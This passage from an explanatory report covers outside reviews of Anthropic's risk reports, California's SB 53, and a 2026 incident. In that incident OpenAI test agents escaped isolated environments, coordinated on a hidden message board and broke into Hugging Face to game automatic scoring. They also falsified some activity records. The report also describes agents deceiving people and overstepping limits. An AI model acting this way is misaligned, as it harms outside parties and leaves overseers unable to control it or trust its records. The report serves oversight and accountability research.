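The argument also had problems that a better survey would not have fixed. Research could become much faster without being fully automated if AI systems ran every experiment and people chose only the overall direction. METR thought AI research was probably an early warning for other fields, but wanted Anthropic to give reasons and evidence.

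METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic had privately shared further supporting evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, but METR also needed evidence from outside the company. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a scientific field. Based on Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. The public use came after Anthropic had decided to release the model, so it can't show that the company had enough evidence at the time.

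METR (2026) published two versions of this review. The original assessed the report as Anthropic had written it, while the updated version took account of corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. The main correction was to the survey count, because Anthropic had counted an employee who never directly answered the question as a "no". The accurate result was that 15 employees had put the chance below 50% and one had not answered. METR also expected Anthropic to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, because the survey had used that word. These changes removed one significant issue and one minor one, but METR still judged the evidence inadequate.

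| Review | METR's view of the risk | Main weakness in the evidence | Anthropic's control over METR's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low | Tests could rule out less than Anthropic thought | Checked it for confidential material and changed nothing |
| March 2026 | Very low but not negligible | Little evidence on the upper limit of the model's abilities | Could redact or veto; METR reworded one minor point |
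| May 2026 | Very low | A survey that could not establish a very low risk | Could redact or veto; made no redactions |

Anthropic's right to veto the two 2026 reviews was broader than the control its July policy describes. METR could say publicly that it was carrying out the reviews, so people would have noticed if one had not appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive information but not block a review.

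The three reports covered different models and questions, so the reviews don't prove that Anthropic's evidence was getting worse. But as the models improved, they passed more of the tests that had once been reassuring, and Anthropic had to rely more on its employees' judgement. METR could criticise that judgement but could not make the company withdraw its conclusion or its model.

### A report that METR wrote itself

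In these reviews, Anthropic decided what to claim and METR assessed the claims. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR chose the questions itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and unpublished information about how the companies used them. METR (2026) said it wrote a private report for each company. Each company could then decide which parts of its unpublished evidence METR could disclose, but none had editorial control over the public report.

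METR looked at whether AI agents working inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm deliberately. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR assessed the agents' abilities using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. To assess how the agents might behave, it collected incidents from system cards, private company reports and its own tests, and gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour.

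The report concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. It also found that agents often deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete hard tasks, but it knew of none that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

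These conclusions are easier to test than a rating of "very low", because METR specified what the agents could and could not do. If a later report found that agents could hide a large rogue deployment, readers would know what had changed.

METR argued that repeating this kind of assessment across a whole company was more promising than assessing one model when it went on sale. METR has an interest in saying so, since it carries out such assessments and was writing to its supporters. But AI agents can cause harm inside a company before release, which is a good reason to assess them there. Participation was voluntary, which is a weakness because a company with more to hide could refuse.

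### What the August 2026 report added

Anthropic's August 2026 report included important information that a release document would probably have left out. For example, it disclosed Model 2, a somewhat more capable model than Mythos 5 that Anthropic planned to use only internally. Mowshowitz noted that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Readers can compare these scores between models, but could not do so with the February survey.

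Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with the news that Anthropic had raised its overall assessment of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Constantin pointed out that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Anthropic chose the higher rating because recent incidents had made it less certain.

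The report also explained how Anthropic had looked for misuse during the eleven-month gap in its biological weapons filters. The company used a model to search every message contractors had sent, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Readers can't verify the figures, but they can see how the company reached its conclusion. Anthropic added that finding the gap made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

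Before publication, Anthropic had its model Claude compare the draft with internal messages, documents and code. Claude's review described the draft as largely faithful but called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely removed one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but did not fully address them before releasing the report. An AI company's own model cannot replace an outside reviewer, and Claude's review noted the conflict of interest, but it did give outsiders a specific redaction to ask about. In March, METR had read every redacted passage, but the August report came out without an outsider's verdict on this redaction.

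The August report was 30 days out of date when it was published. Mowshowitz thought this would have seemed fine a year earlier but now felt like a long time. If the next report appears in mid-February 2027, the information in the August report will be seven months old by then. Anthropic has promised separate updates on models that pose much greater risks, but it can usually leave changes in its safeguards for the next report.

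A schedule can also delay news of a specific failure. The gap in the filters ended in April, and Anthropic included it in a report four months later.

Outside review can make a report even more out of date by the time it is published. Anthropic (2025) focused its pilot sabotage report on evidence up to 20 August 2025, when it sent the main draft to reviewers, and published it 69 days later. METR's May 2026 review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already announced. Anthropic could publish each report immediately and add the outside review later. Readers would get the facts sooner but would have to wait to learn whether an independent expert agreed with the company's interpretation.

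### Whether to verify claims or publish more evidence first

In her September 2026 essay, Cotra argued that the debate about verifying companies' safety claims was "putting the cart before the horse". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A company that reports good results on alignment tests may have trained its model to do well on those tests without making it safer. An auditor could confirm the scores and still not know whether the model was safe.

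Cotra saw several benefits in publishing the evidence behind outside investigations. Other AI companies could try methods that seemed to work. Independent scientists, who have less to gain than company employees from developing AI quickly, could join the debate about safety standards. Outsiders could also more easily judge whether the evaluators had investigated properly or been too friendly to the company, which they could not tell from a verdict alone.

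Cotra wrote that the views were her own, but her employer, METR, does the kind of investigation she recommends and could gain influence if people accepted her argument. Her proposal would also expose METR's work to more criticism, and she acknowledged that METR had withheld the prompts and code it used to investigate a hacking incident.

METR's reviews partly support her argument. Anthropic's rating of "very low" was too imprecise for METR to confirm or refute, so METR could only judge whether the evidence was good enough. If Anthropic had published the survey questions, other researchers could have noticed that the lowest answer covered everything from 0% to 50%.

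However, outsiders can already check many simpler claims. METR found that Anthropic had miscounted a survey response, and METR's questions led the company to correct a statement about training. Neither required a settled science of AI risk. Publishing more might not have exposed the training error, because Anthropic investigated it properly only after METR asked for details. Where evidence has to remain secret, the public must rely on auditors with the kind of access that Brundage and colleagues proposed.

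Companies can therefore let auditors verify basic facts now while publishing more evidence about the harder questions. An auditor could confirm that a company ran the tests it described, reported every attempt and summarised the results accurately. These checks would not show that the risk was low, and an auditor who implied that they did could give people false confidence.

Both approaches require companies to let the findings be published. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked Anthropic to commit to publishing METR's full findings on three incidents.

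## What happened when reports met the law and real incidents

METR can criticise an AI company's evidence, but it can't punish the company. California's attorney general has had some power to punish developers since January 2026, when SB 53 began requiring large ones to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In November the state sued OpenAI over an incident in which its models broke into another company's systems. But SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report that incident, and the state based its case on older laws.

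### What SB 53 requires

SB 53's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Each must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping someone make weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

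Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that it would codify promises developers had already made voluntarily. A company that violates its own framework now breaks the law, but it still writes that framework. SB 53 lists ten subjects the framework must cover but doesn't set a level of safety that models must meet. A company can also weaken its rules later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

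| Document | When the law requires it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Always, with a review at least once a year | The public |
| Transparency report on a model | At or before release | The public |
| Summary of risks from models used internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | The same office |
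| The state's summary of incidents | Yearly from January 2027 | Legislators and the governor, without company names |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

SB 53 exempts the incident reports and the summaries of internal risks from California's public records law because they could contain information that endangers the public. The public therefore cannot read the only risk report that companies must submit on a regular schedule. The state could still use it to hold a company to account, without the help of journalists, customers or rival developers.

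A company can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow the framework. It also breaks the law if it makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, so companies might worry more about bad publicity.

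SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general. These employees could expose a claim about an internal test that no outside reader would recognise as false.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) described the idea behind the law, which is that companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims. The report urged California to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI systems and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

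European rules add a regular check on models already in use. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for both California and the European Union, OpenAI promised to decide every six months whether to update its report on each of its most capable models. California's SB 53 has no equivalent requirement for a model that stays on sale unchanged. But OpenAI does not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, and it releases models often enough that this exception could apply frequently.

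### The risk tiers that OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI published that framework in May 2026. It covers four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and describes three tiers for rating how dangerous a model is. In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

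OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards gave a tier or had sections matching the four kinds of risk. OpenAI had instead rated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, placing Astra in the highest category for cyber risk. The Midas Project pointed out that the framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

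OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices matched legal requirements. OpenAI had described the two documents in much the same way in May, before the accusation. But it had also named the newer document as its official framework under SB 53, so that is the one it has to follow.

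The framework's wording is less firm than the accusation suggests. OpenAI promised to use tiers to estimate risks only "where appropriate and practicable". It set out no tiers for manipulation and described most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. It also promised to publish details of its assessments in system cards "or in other reporting", but did not say it would publish a tier for each model.

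But OpenAI did commit to reviewing the tiers before accepting a model's remaining risk, and SB 53 requires companies to publish a summary of the results of assessments made under their frameworks. If OpenAI assigned tiers privately, the Midas Project can reasonably argue that OpenAI should have disclosed them. If OpenAI assigned none, the dispute is about whether assigning them was practicable and whether its older tests were an adequate substitute. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, though the attorney general could demand the records.

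The two sides had already argued over a similar issue in February. OpenAI rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity, and The Midas Project argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on its own aims. OpenAI answered that its wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had explained this interpretation in the safety report it released with the model.

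It is hard to hold a company to a rule if the company can clarify what the rule means just as it starts to apply. SB 53 may make this problem worse, because the risk of being fined for breaking a clear promise gives companies a reason to make their promises vague.

There is no public sign that California has penalised OpenAI over either accusation. If the state won a case over all three releases and the court counted each release as one violation, OpenAI would pay at most $3 million. Publishing the framework helped outsiders, since the Midas Project could compare it with the system cards and made its accusation public within eleven days of Astra's release. But the Midas Project could not inspect OpenAI's unpublished assessments or sue the company under SB 53.

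### Who disclosed the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their usual safeguards and put them in test environments that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. Some of the models got out of these environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

| Date | Who disclosed it | What the public learned |
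|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible |
| 29 July | Hugging Face | Technical details of the attack |
| 5 August | OpenAI | The AI agents had coordinated on a secret message board, after earlier activity that began in May |
| 26 August | OpenAI | The findings of its investigation, including warnings it had missed |
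| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | An outside analysis of the agents' behaviour |

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal alert on 19 July led the company to investigate. It connected its models to the attack on 20 July and announced this on 21 July.

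OpenAI therefore told the public much faster than a quarterly report would have, and well within the 15 days that SB 53 allows for incidents it covers. It took longer to understand what was happening. In late May, about eight weeks before the announcement, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and gaining access to the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the May finding was, and OpenAI restarted its cyberattack tests after fixing only part of the problem.

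As with the gap in Anthropic's filters, a stricter reporting schedule would have helped only if someone had recognised the problem in time.

Hugging Face had its own records of the attack, so OpenAI was not the only source of information about it. Forlini found Hugging Face's technical account more detailed than OpenAI's 37-page report, which included no code and left out the instructions OpenAI's researchers had given the agents. Outsiders would want to see those instructions to judge whether OpenAI had encouraged the behaviour. Most failures inside an AI company have no outside victim who can publish a second account.

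OpenAI said it had responded by isolating its tests more strictly, restricting internet access and using more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning. It said it had also delayed some of its most advanced training. These are real consequences if OpenAI carried them out, but the public has only the company's word for most of them.

### Why California did not require a report

California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, recounted. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

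- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It does not count if the model does this in a test designed to produce such behaviour.

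Public accounts of the attack describe stolen credentials and private data, not deaths or injuries. The definition involving deception is the closest match, because the agents evaded OpenAI's controls and tried to falsify records of their actions. It would apply only if they were deceiving OpenAI in the sense the law intends and their conduct showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

When Senator Scott Wiener described the bill in July 2025, his examples of incidents companies would have to report included major cyberattacks and loss of control. Under the final text, an escaped model can steal data from another company without its developer having to report it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a broader bill by Wiener in 2024, and Wiener told Pho that the veto was a mistake.

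The confidential summaries of internal risks might have given the state some warning, because the model that drove the attack was for internal use only. But the public cannot find out what OpenAI put in them, and a summary of risk assessments might not mention an individual failure.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or testing. According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), the company was the first major AI developer to request changes to the law, which it had once opposed. Its proposal would require developers to monitor their models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

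That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, though probably not what OpenAI's team saw in May, when an agent had reached the internet but was not known to have broken into anyone else's systems. A rule that also covered serious escapes inside a company would let regulators ask questions before anyone outside the company was harmed. It would also produce more reports of minor problems, so the state would need staff who could identify the important ones.

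### What the outside investigation added

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Media reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal a test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, which OpenAI and the test's designers had not intended.

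The agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the activity records that the researchers evaluated. The changes were small, but an auditor may need to confirm that such records are genuine before using them to judge what a model did and hold its developer to account.

OpenAI originally planned for the researchers to spend two days at its offices, but they spent six. After they raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more complete records. The company was therefore more open than it had to be, and the researchers' criticism improved the evidence.

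OpenAI also decided what the researchers could investigate. The terms covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded the company's response, so the warnings in May and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems were out of scope. The researchers could therefore explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face but not why OpenAI had failed to stop them, and a regulator would probably care more about the second question.

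OpenAI could remove almost any unpublished information from the report. The researchers said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted a removal. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged in a footnote that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this had affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They stood by their conclusions. Their candour helps readers judge the report, but it also shows that investigators who need another invitation have a reason to soften criticism, which is why they should have a legal right of access.

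### Investigations and a lawsuit

A group of state attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI after the attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued OpenAI on 16 November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026).

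The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own policies. The complaint's first page cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

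The state could compare OpenAI's public statements about safety with the company's conduct. Supporters of disclosure hope reports will work this way, because a company takes a risk when it publishes an assurance it cannot justify. But other developers could respond to the case by making fewer or vaguer statements.

The state also complained that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state said the company had refused to provide detailed information about all of them, so outsiders do not know how many were serious. In Bovens's terms, OpenAI was now answering to a forum that could reject its account and demand a fuller one.

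The complaint and OpenAI's August account also differ on how the company discovered its role. According to the state, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI wrote that its own alert led to the discovery and that it then notified Hugging Face. A court can order a company to produce the internal messages and security records that could settle this.

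European regulators may apply more pressure. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from tests and hacked other systems. In October, The Next Web wrote in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contained and tested their models.

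The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million, far more than the penalty for a few violations of SB 53. But some lawyers argue that the European law exempts research, which could leave the Commission without authority over internal testing.

### A model that OpenAI decided not to release

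On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had abandoned plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had problems with deception and with keeping to authorised tasks.

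OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month despite unfavorable findings in its system card. Internal tests changed the company's decision about GPT-6.1, but the public learned about it from the press. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a company makes a model available to others, so a developer that shelves a model need not publish its test results.

| Case | How outsiders found out | What they could check | Consequences by early December |
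|---|---|---|---|
| Missing risk tiers | By comparing OpenAI's framework with its system cards | That the cards gave no tiers, but not whether OpenAI had assigned any | None publicly known |
| Attack on Hugging Face | From Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Much of the attack, but less about OpenAI's failure to stop it | Changes at OpenAI, a state lawsuit and planned European investigations |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | From press reports | Very little | OpenAI shelved the release |

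If developers publish safety results only for the models they release, outsiders mainly see results for models that passed. They cannot tell how often models fail or how close the released ones came to failing. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and people would need the results for GPT-6.1 to judge how much had improved. Developers could publish a short account of each model they shelve for safety reasons, stating which tests it failed and by how much. Making this mandatory might discourage them from shelving models, so regulators might start by requiring a confidential report.
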